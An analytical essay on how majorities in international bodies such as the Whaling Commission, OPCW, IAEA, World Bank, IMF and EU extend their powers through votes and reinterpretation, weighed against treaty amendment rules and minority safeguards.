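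Antigua and Barbuda also failed to pass a resolution on the "sustainable use" of whales, which could have led back to commercial hunting. *Petition calls on Antigua and Barbuda to support a ban on commercial* (The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, 2026) reports that the country had withdrawn similar drafts in 2022 and 2024. Grenada, which was not a sponsor, withdrew the latest one on the last day, according to *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* (Alberts, 2026). The moratorium may matter less in future because Iceland's government plans a bill that could permanently end commercial whaling there.

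### Did the majority replace the treaty's purpose?

Whaling states say that the majority has turned a treaty about managing whaling into one against whaling, without amending it. They can quote the preamble, in which the parties agreed to conserve whales and "thus make possible the orderly development of the whaling industry". Article V also requires Schedule amendments to rest on scientific findings and consider the interests of the industry and its consumers. The Scientific Committee had not recommended a blanket ban in 1982. It later developed a method for calculating safe catches, which the Commission accepted in 1994 but has never used to set a commercial quota.

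The majority replies that the parties gave the Commission the power to adapt the rules. Article V allows it to protect species, close waters and set the maximum catch, and the text does not require that maximum to be above zero. *Separate opinion of Judge Cançado Trindade* states that the convention contains a mechanism for its own evolution as conditions change. The full Court also called the convention "an evolving instrument", but added that amendments and recommendations "cannot alter its object and purpose", which it took to be both conservation and sustainable exploitation.

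The majority has the better case on the moratorium. It followed the treaty's procedure, reached the three-quarters threshold and left each state free to object. Its case is weaker on the resolutions, where it used simple-majority votes to seek what it lacked the three-quarters majority to adopt, and the Court refused to treat the result as an agreement. The whaling states' best argument is that, in the decades since 1990, a pause that the Commission promised to review has become permanent without another three-quarters vote. But the text did not provide for the limits to expire, and the whaling states did not secure an end date in 1982.

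A safeguard tied to whaling itself might have worked better. The 1948 maritime treaty reserved committee seats for the states with the largest fleets, whereas the whaling convention gives landlocked Switzerland and Mongolia the same vote as Norway.

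## New powers for chemical and nuclear inspectors

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) both came to need powers that their treaties did not plainly give. The OPCW's members added one by a contested vote, while the IAEA's Board concluded that existing agreements already gave it some and asked states to consent to the rest. The OPCW carries out the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention for its 193 members. They cannot exempt themselves from a new rule by objecting in time, as members of the Whaling Commission can. The convention protects a minority mainly by being very hard to amend. The IAEA has a separate inspection agreement with each state.

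### One negative vote

Under Article XV of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a special Amendment Conference considers a proposed amendment if at least a third of the members support doing so. The amendment passes if a majority of all members vote for it, "with no State Party casting a negative vote". It enters into force for every member once all the states that voted for it have ratified it.

Every member therefore has a veto, but must attend and vote no to use it. An amendment can bind a state that abstained or stayed away, even if that state never ratifies it. This is stricter than the Vienna Convention's default rule, under which the amendment would not bind that state.

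Changes to the annexes, which list the chemicals and set out the detailed inspection rules, can follow an easier route if they are purely administrative or technical. The 41-member Executive Council recommends the change, and the recommendation takes effect unless a member objects within 90 days. If a member objects, the proposal goes to the Conference of the States Parties, where all members sit. The Conference decides by its usual rule for matters of substance, and it can also decide whether the change really is technical. In November 2019 the Conference used this route to add the Novichok nerve agents to the list of controlled chemicals. The drafters excluded from this route the rules on challenge inspections, which a member can demand at short notice on another member's territory.

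The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article VIII* sets the rule for other decisions. On matters of substance, the Conference should seek consensus. If members cannot agree, the chair defers the vote for 24 hours and keeps seeking consensus, after which two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide. If members dispute whether a question is substantive, it is treated as substantive unless two-thirds agree that it is procedural. This is stronger protection than the UN General Assembly provides, where a simple majority settles such disputes.

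But the convention has no rule on who decides whether a proposal is an ordinary decision or an amendment. Two-thirds of those voting can pass a decision, while one opponent can defeat an amendment. The members fought over this classification in 2018. It could also matter for a draft US–China agreement to halt superintelligence, which borrows from the convention.

### The vote of June 2018

During Syria's civil war, OPCW fact-finders could establish whether someone had used chemical weapons, but not who. In August 2015 the Security Council created a joint UN–OPCW team to identify the attackers. It blamed the armed group ISIL for some attacks and Syrian government forces for several others, including a sarin attack at Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. The team's mandate ended in November 2017 after Russia vetoed an extension. *OPCW Granted Mandate to Place Blame* (*Arms Control Today*) reports that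 Russian vetoes also blocked attempts to restart investigations, and that the OPCW's Director-General, Ahmet Üzümcü, called the lack of attribution a "major gap". In March 2018 someone used a Novichok agent against a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England.

Eleven states then asked for a special session of the Conference, which required the support of a third of the members. According to the OPCW's *Report of the Fourth Special Session* (2018), Britain submitted a draft at the session on 26 and 27 June with the support of 30 other states. Belarus, Burundi, Iran, Kazakhstan and Venezuela each proposed an amendment to it, and none won more than 23 votes. Russia and China withdrew their own draft in favour of one from Burundi, which Burundi withdrew after the British text passed.

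The Conference adopted the British draft by 82 votes to 24. SIPRI, a research institute in Stockholm, counts 26 abstentions. The draft needed 71 of the 106 votes cast, and 18 more votes against would have defeated it. It would not have met either requirement for an amendment, which are support from a majority of all 193 members and no votes against.

Some opponents were not allies of Russia or Syria. India voted against all five amendments to the British draft, then against the draft itself. The Philippines and South Africa also voted no.

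In its 2018 decision *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use*, the OPCW's Conference instructed the secretariat to "put in place arrangements to identify the perpetrators" of chemical attacks in Syria. This covered attacks that the fact-finders had confirmed or thought likely, and cases on which the joint team had not reported. The Conference was more cautious about other countries, allowing a member investigating an attack on its own territory to ask the Director-General for experts to help identify the attackers. The decision also mentions the value of "universal attribution" but sets up no way to carry it out.

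### Was it an amendment in disguise?

The convention does not expressly let the OPCW name the users of chemical weapons. The sponsors relied on Article VIII, which empowers the Conference to decide any question related to the convention, review compliance with it and promote its purpose. The article also requires the secretariat to carry out functions the Conference delegates to it.

The sponsors' most specific support came from the annex on inspections, which requires inspectors investigating an alleged attack to report any information they collect that might identify the origin of the weapons. The Conference used similar language in 2018 when it instructed the secretariat to identify perpetrators by reporting information "potentially relevant to the origin" of the weapons. Although the wording is similar, naming an attacker goes further than reporting where a chemical came from.

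Two days after the vote, the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Russia's Position on Entrusting the OPCW with Attributive Functions* (2018) called the decision unlawful. It argued that no OPCW organ had a mandate to assign responsibility, and that members could create such a mandate only by amending the convention under Article XV. It also said that the decision imposed commitments states had not accepted when they joined, and that attribution was part of the Security Council's exclusive power to coerce states.

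The argument about new commitments has some force. Using chemical weapons was already illegal, and the decision gave its new task to the secretariat, not to states. But Article VII of the convention obliges members to cooperate with the organisation in all its functions, so a new function can increase what they must do. All members, including those that voted against the decision, also pay for the new work. Russia complained that the OPCW had added four million euros to its budget for attribution. That November, the Conference approved the 2019 budget by 99 votes to 27.

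The argument about the Security Council is weaker. Orakhelashvili (2020) considers the decision unlawful in *The Attribution Decision Adopted by the OPCW's Conference of States Parties*, but even he accepts that establishing responsibility is not in itself enforcement. He mainly objects to how the decision divides work inside the OPCW. Under the convention, the secretariat reports doubts about compliance to the Executive Council, which can take them to the Conference. In his view, the 2018 decision reversed this process by sending the question of responsibility down to a technical body. He thinks the Conference might have been able to set up an investigation itself.

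Orakhelashvili also argues that the convention's inspections concern the possession of chemical weapons, not their use. This is hard to reconcile with the annex, which has a part on investigating alleged use. He makes a stronger point when he asks how the secretariat could investigate without the power to enter the country. A Security Council resolution obliged Syria to give the joint team access, and the Conference could not impose an equivalent obligation.

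In *国際機関設立条約の解釈規則*, an article on how to interpret treaties that create international organisations, Masahiko Asada (浅田, 2022) broadly accepts the decision as a use of implied powers, which an organisation needs for its work although its treaty does not state them. Attribution may deter attacks, which would serve the convention's aim of ruling out the use of chemical weapons completely. But Asada finds it odd to imply a new power when a similar express one is available. Challenge inspections already give members a way to investigate suspected use, with detailed rules and no veto, and members had not used them in Syria.

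He then asks whether later practice could settle the matter, and compares two opinions of the International Court of Justice. In 1996 the Court refused to answer a question from the World Health Organization about the legality of nuclear weapons, because the question fell outside the organisation's functions. A single resolution, adopted despite 40 votes against, could not show that the organisation's members agreed otherwise. In 2004, however, the Court held that the General Assembly could act on a dispute while the Security Council was dealing with it, despite the wording of Article 12 of the UN Charter. It relied on the Assembly's accepted practice and did not examine how states had voted.

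Asada infers that an organisation can make up for a lack of unanimity by repeating a practice. On this view, the legal basis for attribution was uncertain in 2018 but grows stronger as the secretariat conducts more investigations. He also cites a contrary view that such practice counts only if no state openly protests, and Russia has protested throughout. If Asada is right, a majority can gradually acquire a power by using it over a minority's objections, which is close to what Guinea's delegate feared at the Vienna conference in 1968.

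No court has ruled on the decision. The convention allows the Conference or the Executive Council to request an advisory opinion if the General Assembly authorises it, but Russia did not have a majority in either body. In November 2018 Russia and China proposed that a group of experts review the matter, but lost the vote 82 to 30.

The text can support the decision, because the convention lets the Conference delegate functions and provides for inspectors to report on the origin of weapons. The sponsors had a weaker case for treating such a disputed addition as an ordinary decision.

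### What the investigators have done since

The secretariat set up an Investigation and Identification Team. In its first report, published in April 2020, the team found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine at Ltamenah in March 2017. The Executive Council then voted to adopt a decision on Syria's possession and use of chemical weapons, according to the American security news site HSToday. Syria did not do what the Council asked, and in April 2021 the Conference suspended its voting rights by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions.

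By February 2024 the team had published three more reports. In two it blamed the Syrian air force for chlorine attacks at Saraqib and Douma in 2018, and in the other it blamed ISIL for a mustard gas attack at Marea in 2015. Assad's government refused to admit the team, which relied on samples, witnesses, satellite images and outside experts.

The secretariat has not tried to extend this work to other countries. In the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General to the Conference of the States Parties* (2025), Üzümcü's successor, Fernando Arias, said that general authority to identify attackers in any member state had been "out of the question" in 2018. He interpreted "universal attribution" as a principle, and said that members would have to authorise investigations outside Syria case by case. TASS's *OPCW has no right to identify users of chemical weapons* (2025) reports that Russia's representative,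 Vladimir Tarabrin, had also said a month earlier that the decision concerned only Syria, though he still called it a violation of the convention.

### What nuclear inspectors could already do

Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA inspections. The standard inspection agreement dates from 1971 and covers "all" nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities. In practice, inspectors mostly checked declared material at declared sites. The agreement limits routine inspections to agreed points within those sites, requires the IAEA to protect commercial secrets and lets a state reject individual inspectors.

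After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with special powers from the Security Council discovered that Iraq had been running a secret nuclear weapons programme. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, a research centre that the IAEA visited regularly. The programme had gone undetected largely because routine inspections covered only the places Iraq had declared.

The IAEA's Board of Governors first relied on the existing agreements. In February 1992 it reaffirmed that the Agency could make special inspections at undeclared locations if a state's information was inadequate. The standard agreement already provided for these inspections, but the Agency had not used them to search for hidden sites. The Board expected them to be rare.

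North Korea soon tested this power. In February 1993 the Agency asked to inspect two sites that it suspected of holding evidence of undeclared plutonium production. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Agency had the legal right to ask for access but no means of obtaining it, and the Board referred the case to the Security Council.

### What needed fresh consent

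In 1993 the IAEA's secretariat began a review of inspections that sorted possible reforms by whether the Agency already had the authority to make them. By 1995 the Board had accepted that inspectors could take environmental samples at places they were already entitled to enter, since dust can reveal undeclared work. Inspectors could also make more use of unannounced inspections and outside information. The Board said inspections should check whether a state's declarations were complete as well as correct.

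This was a large change in practice, but it had a good basis in the text. A state that promises to accept inspections on all its nuclear material can't reasonably limit them to the part it chooses to declare. Iran and some lawyers have argued that the Agency's authority under the standard agreement is narrower.

Other reforms concerned places with no nuclear material, such as workshops that make parts for the centrifuges that enrich uranium. The standard agreement focuses on nuclear material, so the Board did not claim that it already covered routine access to these places. A committee open to all members negotiated a new text, which the Board approved in May 1997 as the model Additional Protocol.

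A state that accepts the protocol must report on more of its nuclear industry, including mines, research and the manufacture of certain equipment. Inspectors can usually visit additional locations at 24 hours' notice, and the state can shield commercial or security secrets during a visit. More than 140 states have brought a protocol into force, but Argentina, Brazil and Egypt have long declined to.

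The IAEA could use an optional protocol because it has a separate inspection agreement with each state, so one state's refusal did not prevent others from accepting the protocol. The OPCW's members could have tried an optional protocol on attribution too, but Syria would have been very unlikely to sign it.

### Iran and early design information

One change took a middle course between reinterpretation and a new treaty. The standard agreement requires states to provide design information on new facilities "as early as possible" before nuclear material arrives, and leaves the deadline to technical arrangements with each state. The usual deadline had been 180 days before the material arrived. In 1992 the Board asked for the information as soon as a state decided to build. States could accept the new deadline by exchanging letters with the Agency.

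Iran accepted the new deadline in February 2003. In March 2007, after the Security Council tightened sanctions, Iran announced it was returning to the old deadline because its parliament had not ratified the new one. The Agency replied that neither side could change the arrangements alone.

In September 2009 Iran disclosed an enrichment plant it was building inside a mountain near Qom. No nuclear material had arrived, so the disclosure met the old deadline, but it was years late under the new one. Earlier that year the Agency's legal adviser had told the Board that Iran was acting inconsistently with its obligations, but that it was difficult to call this a breach of the inspection agreement itself. Iran applied the new deadline again under the 2015 nuclear deal, then stopped in February 2021.

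The Agency had the better argument, since Iran had accepted the deadline in writing. But the reform was adopted informally, which was quicker and also let Iran deny that its consent counted.

### The state-level concept

For decades the IAEA planned inspections mainly around each facility and the amount of nuclear material in it. In the 2000s its secretariat began to plan for each state as a whole, considering the state's nuclear industry, its possible routes to a weapon and all the information available. Under this approach, which became known as the state-level concept, countries with similar facilities can receive different numbers of inspections.

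Russia openly challenged the concept in 2012, and other critics included Argentina, Brazil and Iran. They feared that the secretariat would treat states unequally, rely on intelligence from their rivals and change the inspection system without proper approval from the members. The secretariat answered that the standard agreement already lets it consider the features of a state's nuclear industry when it decides how often to inspect.

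In 2013 and 2014 the secretariat set out the concept in two reports to the Board. It gave assurances that the concept created no new rights or obligations and that inspectors would stay within each state's own agreement. The IAEA's General Conference, where all members sit, welcomed these assurances in September 2014. The reform went ahead, but its critics obtained a written statement of its limits that they can cite in later disputes.

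### Speed, coverage and consent

| | OPCW attribution | IAEA measures under existing agreements | Additional Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | About 7 months after the joint team's mandate ended | First measures within a year of the discoveries in Iraq, others by 1995 | About 6 years to agree a text, then separate acceptance by each state |
| Coverage | Attacks in Syria | States with standard agreements | More than 140 states |
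| Main resistance | Assad's Syria refused access, and Russia rejects the mandate | North Korea refused a special inspection, and Iran disputed the design deadline | Some states never joined, and Iran stopped applying it |
| Source of consent | Two-thirds vote | Board decisions, with letters from states for the design deadline | Each state's own acceptance |

The Additional Protocol has the strongest claim to legitimacy because no state has to accept it. Its main weakness is that a government with something to hide can therefore stay out. Iran signed the protocol in 2003 and applied it without ratifying it, but stopped in 2006, resumed in 2016 and stopped again in 2021.

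Voting let the OPCW act quickly and cover a state that would never have consented, but it also caused a lasting dispute over whether the investigators have any authority. Russia remains a member, but it has not accepted the investigators' findings, and it lost its seat on the Executive Council in 2023.

Inspected states lost different protections in the two organisations. At the OPCW, a government accused of a chemical attack could no longer count on the secretariat not to name those responsible, or on an ally's veto in the Security Council to block an investigation. If giving the secretariat this role did require a treaty amendment, every member also lost its veto over that change. At the IAEA, states could no longer expect inspectors to ask only about declared material, and the state-level concept made the number of inspections less predictable.

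There is a good case that these changes served the treaties. Limits on inspectors protect states that comply from needless cost, leaks and harassment. Neither treaty gave Iraq a right to build a bomb in secret or Syria a right to use sarin without being identified. A ban is also unlikely to deter a government that can break it without anyone officially saying so.

However, a majority could use the same argument to justify almost any new power. The IAEA's Board dealt with this problem by accepting that some useful powers were beyond its existing authority. It is also hard to show that attribution has deterred anyone, because most of the known attacks in Syria came before the team began work.

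## The World Bank and the IMF: boards that interpret their own powers

The boards of the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) decide what their own treaties mean, and each member's share of the vote depends largely on how much money it has put in. "The Bank" here means the World Bank's original arm, the International Bank for Reconstruction and Development (IBRD), which lends for development. The IMF lends to countries running short of foreign currency. Forty-four governments negotiated both treaties at Bretton Woods, New Hampshire, in July 1944. Each treaty sets an exact and very high majority for amendments. But the boards have used decisions that needed only half the votes to greatly change what they may ask of a borrower.

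### Votes by weight

Votes at the IMF are weighted by quota, the sum each member must contribute. A member has one vote for every 100,000 special drawing rights (SDRs, the IMF's unit of account) in its quota, plus the same number of "basic votes" as every other member. By the IMF's count in 2012, the United States had 421,961 votes and Tuvalu had 755, 737 of them basic votes. The Bank uses a similar system based on shares of its capital.

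Weighted voting makes it easier to get powerful states to join but leaves weaker states more exposed, according to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), a rough research note that relies partly on conversations with language models. One proposal for a joint AGI project would also weight votes.

Most decisions need a simple majority of the votes cast, but an amendment needs acceptance by three-fifths of the members, holding 85% of the total voting power. The United States can block an amendment alone, since it has about 16.5% of the votes in the IMF and, according to the World Bank's *United States*, had 16.05% in the Bank in April 2026. No other country can, because Japan, the second-largest member of both, has only around 6 or 7%.

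The three-fifths requirement protects small states. The IMF has 191 members, so 115 must accept an amendment and any 77 can block it, however few votes they have. A few rights have stronger protection. Each member must agree before anyone can remove its right to withdraw, for example, and the IMF cannot change a member's quota without its consent.

### Who settles what the treaties mean

Under the World Bank's *IBRD Articles of Agreement*, the Executive Directors, 25 officials who represent the member states at headquarters, decide any question of interpretation between a member and the Bank or between members. A member that disagrees with their decision can take the question to the Board of Governors, usually finance ministers, "whose decision shall be final". Neither step involves a court. The Bank and the IMF may ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion under their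 agreements with the United Nations, but neither ever has.

The IMF's rule is similar, with one addition from 1969. An appeal to its governors is supposed to go first to a special committee in which each member has one vote, and the governors can overrule the committee only with 85% of the total voting power. This would have given small states a real say over interpretation, but the governors never set up the committee.

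Interpretation takes far fewer votes than amendment. States holding 40% of the votes can defeat an amendment, but they cannot stop the directors from adopting an interpretation. The United States has no formal veto over interpretations, although few directors would want to adopt one that Washington strongly opposed. In practice the boards seldom vote or issue formal interpretations. Instead, the Bank's general counsel writes an opinion, the directors act on it, and the new reading takes hold because no member appeals.

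### The ban on political considerations

Article IV, section 10 of the Bank's treaty is the safeguard that matters most to borrowing states. It forbids the Bank and its officers to "interfere in the political affairs of any member" or to be influenced by a member's "political character". It also provides that "only economic considerations shall be relevant to their decisions". The section still appears under the heading "Political Activity Prohibited" in the treaty as last amended in 2012.

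The Bank at first read the ban strictly. In 1965 the UN General Assembly asked international institutions to withhold help from Portugal, because of its colonies, and from South Africa, because of apartheid. The Bank lent to both in 1966. Its general counsel, Aron Broches, argued that section 10 left it no choice. The UN's lawyers thought the section barred meddling in domestic politics and discrimination over a country's form of government, but did not require the Bank to ignore conduct that the United Nations had condemned. The Bank's interpretation prevailed because the General Assembly could not overrule the Bank's directors.

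### How the general counsels widened "economic"

By the end of the 1980s the Bank was blaming the failure of many of its African projects on how governments were run. In December 1990 Ibrahim Shihata, then general counsel, wrote a memorandum on whether the Bank could address this. Under his test, the Bank could consider a political matter only if its economic effect was direct and outweighed its political side. Civil service reform, public accounting and working courts met the test, because Shihata understood governance as the orderly management of a country's resources.

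He also listed what remained forbidden. The Bank could not favour one form of government, take sides in party politics, or act for donor countries that wanted to change a borrower's political direction. Its staff could not base their advice on how a particular member might react. Civil and political rights stayed largely outside the Bank's mandate, unless violations became so extensive that they damaged the economy or breached binding decisions of the Security Council.

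The Bank next took up corruption. James Wolfensohn, who became its president in 1995, liked to recall that the Bank's lawyers had warned him against using "the C-word" because corruption was political. He decided to call it an economic problem, and in October 1996 he told the governors that the Bank had to deal with "the cancer of corruption". The legal argument for this was good, since the treaty already required the Bank to ensure that borrowers spent its loans on the intended purpose, with attention to economy and efficiency. The Bank's 1997 policy applied Shihata's test to corruption in general. The Bank could act where corruption harmed development or its own projects, but had to stay out of its purely political aspects.

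Roberto Dañino's January 2006 opinion went further. He held that where human rights were relevant to the Bank's economic work, the treaty permitted the Bank to consider them and sometimes required it to. He relied less than Shihata had on the division between economic and political rights. But he saw the Bank's role as helping members meet obligations they had already accepted, not enforcing them. Dañino left the Bank soon afterwards, and the directors never formally adopted his opinion. His successor, Ana Palacio, said it allowed the Bank to act on human rights but did not oblige it to.

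In February 2012 Anne-Marie Leroy, the next general counsel, issued a legal note on criminal justice. The Bank had long paid for civil courts but had mostly avoided police, prosecutors and prisons. Her note allowed such work only if the project had a sound economic reason and was designed to keep the Bank out of the country's political affairs. Under this test, the Bank could pay to train prosecutors but could not influence whom they prosecuted.

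All of these opinions depended on the meaning of "economic." Almost anything a government does has some economic effect, so the limit depends on how large and direct the effect must be, and the Bank's lawyers decide that. In *The Lawful Scope of Human Rights Criteria in World Bank Credit Decisions*, Ciorciari considers whether human rights violations are themselves "economic considerations" in the ordinary meaning of the words.

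The Bank's reinterpretation has some basis in the treaty, which tells it to promote development, and a lender that ignored theft by officials would waste other members' money. Some critics complain that the ban is still too strong. Philip Alston, then a UN expert on extreme poverty, called the Bank a "human rights-free zone" in 2015 and accused it of using section 10 as an excuse. Still, a government that joined in 1960 had reason to expect the Bank would stay out of its courts and civil service, and never got to vote on an amendment.

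The governments that founded the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development wrote a political condition into its treaty. The treaty, signed in May 1990, limits the bank's purpose to countries "committed to and applying" multiparty democracy. Shihata wrote his memorandum seven months later for the World Bank, whose treaty forbids it to let a member's political character influence its decisions.

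The Bank tested the remaining limits in August 2023, when it stopped approving new public loans to Uganda because of a law that punishes some homosexual acts with death. It said the law contradicted its values, but it also relied on its rules against discrimination in projects. Uganda's president, Yoweri Museveni, accused the Bank of using money to coerce his country. The Bank resumed lending in June 2025 with measures meant to protect people from exclusion. Broches probably could not have approved the suspension under the reading he defended in 1966.

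The United States is the Bank's largest shareholder, and its Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, wants both institutions to give up work on climate, gender and social issues, which he says strays from their core mandates (Fitzgerald, 2026, *US Treasury's Bessent repeats calls for IMF and World Bank to drop*). A majority of directors could drop this work without amending the treaty text, just as earlier majorities took it on. The American veto, which the article mentions, doesn't cover ordinary policy, so Bessent's leverage probably comes more from the two institutions' need for American money.

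### Loan conditions at the IMF

Under the IMF's 1944 treaty, a member "shall be entitled" to buy foreign currency from the Fund, within limits based on its quota, if it "represents" that it needs the money for payments consistent with the treaty. John Maynard Keynes, who led the British delegation, wanted access to be almost automatic. The Americans, who expected to supply most of the money, wanted the Fund to be able to refuse. The final wording favoured Keynes on its face, although the treaty also referred to lending under "adequate safeguards" for the Fund's money.

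The IMF's Executive Board restricted the Fund's lending by interpretation. In 1946, at American request, it ruled that the Fund could lend only for temporary balance-of-payments problems. In 1948 it decided that the Fund could, with good reason, challenge a member's statement of need. The United States questioned many loan requests in these years, and by 1950 lending had almost stopped.

On 13 February 1952 the Board adopted the policy that became known as conditionality. The Fund would judge a request to draw by whether the member's problem was temporary and whether its policies would solve it in time to repay, normally within three to five years. A member could still draw an amount roughly equal to the gold it had paid in, with almost no questions from the Fund. That October the Board set general terms for the stand-by arrangement, under which a country agrees its policies with the Fund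 in advance and can then draw any amount up to a set limit.

The treaty's first amendment, which came into force in July 1969, brought the text into line with the Fund's practice. It required the Fund to adopt policies that would keep the use of its money temporary. It also barred the Fund from challenging a member that drew only its gold portion. This gave borrowers a small written right when they had already been without a larger one for 17 years.

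The Board could plausibly argue that it had only applied the phrase "adequate safeguards". But the United States had about 30% of the votes in 1952, and the states most likely to need loans had little chance of outvoting the states that would lend. An amendment then would have needed three-fifths of the members and 80% of the votes, which would at least have forced a bargain like the one in 1969.

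### Waiting for Congress

No board has tried to reinterpret the 85% rule. In December 2010 the IMF's governors agreed to double quotas, shift voting power towards countries such as Brazil, China and Mexico, and amend the treaty so that members would elect all the executive directors. The Congressional Research Service's *IMF Reforms* (2014) explains that key parts of the package could take effect only if 113 members with 85% of the votes accepted them. The United States then had 16.75% of the votes, enough to block them, and its executive branch could not accept them without approval from Congress.

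Congress took five years to approve the amendment. Devex's *3 things to know about IMF quota reform* records that this approval gave the amendment the majority it had lacked, and the IMF dates its entry into force to 26 January 2016. During the delay, other members considered separating the quota increase from the amendment, but any change in quotas also needs 85% of the vote, so the United States could block that too. The IMF relied on money borrowed from its members in the meantime.

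In December 2023 the governors approved a 50% increase in every quota, which takes effect only when members with 85% of total quotas have consented. The IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2025) reports that 132 members with 72.78% of quotas had consented by 29 October 2025. The United States was not among them. It holds about 17.4% of the total and the other members together hold only about 82.6%, so the increase cannot take effect without American consent. Afghanistan, Myanmar and Venezuela, which are included in the 82.6%, currently cannot consent.

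The Executive Board can extend the deadline by a simple majority, but such a majority cannot put the proposal into effect. The Board has extended the deadline repeatedly, most recently to 15 November 2026, in the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2026).

In June 2026 French Hill, a Republican congressman from Arkansas, proposed a law authorising American consent. *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Hill, 2026) attached conditions, one of which would generally have required the United States to oppose a larger weight for China's currency in the SDR. In October, IANS's *US urges stronger IMF role against 'distortionary policies'* reported that Bessent was still seeking congressional approval. The veto therefore lets members of Congress ask for things unrelated to quotas.

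Even if Congress agrees, the balance between members will barely move, because every quota grows by the same proportion. The shares that the IMF used to count consents were these:

| Member | Share of IMF quotas |
|---|---|
| United States | About 17.4% |
| Japan | 6.47% |
| China | 6.40% |
| Germany | 5.59% |
| France | 4.23% |
| United Kingdom | 4.23% |
| India | 2.75% |

Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, the original members of the BRICS group, have 14.82% between them, just too little to block a quota increase. With Egypt, Indonesia, Iran and the United Arab Emirates, which joined later, they have 17.47%. The nine countries could therefore exercise a second veto if they agreed to, though all have consented to the current increase.

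China's share is the most out of line with the size of its economy. The Standard's *China's funding of development institutions is up sharply* puts its share of the World Bank at about 6%, less than half what it would be under the economic formula, and reports that American and other Western officials have slowed change. The IMF (2026) says in the Diriyah principles of April 2026 that members will work on a new quota formula but should avoid "excessive change" in any member's share in a single review. The United States would lose its IMF veto if its voting share fell by about one and a half percentage points, unless members also raised the threshold.

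### Did the number hold because it was exact?

One explanation for the difference is the wording. A lawyer can argue in good faith that corruption is an economic matter, but nobody can claim that 83.5% meets an 85% threshold. Another explanation is that the strongest members wanted to keep the threshold but interpret the phrases loosely. The delay over the 2010 reform fits both explanations, because the threshold was exact and the United States also wanted to keep it.

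The threshold's history favours the rival explanation. Both treaties originally required only 80% of the votes for an amendment. In 1969 the IMF's treaty began to require 85% for certain decisions, including the creation of SDRs. This suited the six countries of the European Economic Community, which together had enough votes to block such decisions. As the American share fell towards 20%, members raised the threshold for amendments to 85% as well, in 1978 at the IMF and in 1989 at the Bank. Members therefore did change the threshold when it stopped giving the United States a veto, but they did so by formal amendment.

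The IMF's exchange-rate rule is a better test because it set an exact limit that the strongest members wanted to escape. The original treaty required members to keep their currencies within 1% of an agreed value. In December 1971 the main industrial countries agreed on margins of 2.25%, and the Executive Board tolerated them as a temporary measure. By March 1973 the major currencies were floating, which the treaty did not allow. Members legalised floating only in 1978. The exact limit did not stop powerful states, but it made their departure from the treaty obvious, and they eventually had to ask the other members for an amendment.

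A board can also reinterpret precise wording that no longer makes sense. The Bank's treaty defines its capital in American dollars "of the weight and fineness in effect on July 1, 1944", that is, in gold. Governments later abolished the official gold price. In the 1980s the Bank's directors ruled that, until the treaty was amended, the phrase would mean the SDR at its 1974 value of $1.20635. This is weak evidence about safeguards because no outvoted minority had much to lose, but it counts against the idea that exact terms are immune to reinterpretation.

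Vaguely worded protections can last a long time. The Bank kept lending to South Africa in 1966 against the wishes of most UN members, because its lawyers and largest shareholders accepted a strict reading of Section 10. It loosened that reading once major donors wanted governance reform in return for their money. On this evidence, power is a better explanation than wording of which protections last, though wording explains how they change. Borrowers would have been in a stronger position in 1952 or 1990 if a new interpretation had needed the same 85% majority as an amendment, but that rule would also have let the United States veto every later attempt to correct an interpretation.

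## The European Union: unanimity and the choice of legal basis

Every European Union measure must rest on an article of the EU treaties, called its legal basis, which determines how governments vote on the measure. If two articles could plausibly support the same measure and only one requires unanimity, choosing the other removes every government's veto. A majority in the UN General Assembly can do much the same by deciding that a question is not "important". But an outvoted EU government can challenge the choice of legal basis in a court whose rulings are binding.

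Ministers from the 27 member states vote in the Council of the EU (the Council). Most treaty articles require a qualified majority, which means at least 55% of the members, currently 15 states, with at least 65% of the EU's population. Thirteen states can block a proposal, as can four with more than 35% of the population. Abstaining has the same effect as voting against, because both percentages are based on all member states. The 55% threshold rises to 72% if the proposal does not come from the European Commission, the EU's executive, or from its foreign policy chief. Taxation, the admission of new members and most of foreign policy, including sanctions, still need unanimity, which an abstention does not prevent.

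### The Luxembourg Compromise

For about two decades, governments had a veto that the treaties did not give them. The 1957 Treaty of Rome, which created the European Economic Community, extended majority voting to farm policy and trade from January 1966. A qualified majority was 12 of the six members' 17 votes, and France had four, so it could not block a proposal alone. President Charles de Gaulle objected to the extension of majority voting and to a Commission plan to give the Community its own revenue. From July 1965, French ministers boycotted the Council for about seven months.

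This boycott succeeded, unlike the Soviet Union's boycott of the Security Council in 1950. In late January 1966 the six governments agreed a text in Luxembourg. Under this text, when a majority could decide but "very important interests" of a member were at stake, ministers would try to find, within a reasonable time, a solution everyone could accept. France added that discussion must continue until all agreed. The other five did not accept this, and the text recorded the disagreement. Nobody amended the treaty, so a majority could still legally decide.

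In practice it seldom did. If a government said that a vital interest was at stake, the chair usually avoided calling a vote. The other members accepted this partly because each might want the same treatment later.

In May 1982 Britain invoked the Luxembourg compromise against a rise in farm prices, mainly to get a better deal on its budget contribution. The Belgian chair called a vote anyway. Britain, Denmark and Greece refused to take part, but the other seven members had 45 of the 63 votes, exactly the number required, so the veto would have held if any one of them had also refused. Even France voted with the majority, because it believed Britain's real concern was the budget and not farm prices. West Germany was still able to use the compromise to block a cut in cereal prices in 1985.

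The veto then faded as governments came to want more decisions than unanimity allowed. The Single European Act, a treaty amendment in force from July 1987, extended majority voting to much of the law needed for a single market. The same month, the Council changed its rules so that a majority of members could make the chair call a vote. In a 1988 case about growth hormones in livestock, the Court of Justice held that the treaty's voting rules are "not at the disposal of the Member States or of the institutions themselves". Under this principle, the compromise has no legal force, although the Court was not ruling on it.

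The exception is foreign policy, where governments wrote a similar veto into the text in the 1997 Treaty of Amsterdam. It covers the few decisions that a majority can take, and a member can use it to stop the vote for "vital and stated reasons of national policy", in the treaty's current wording.

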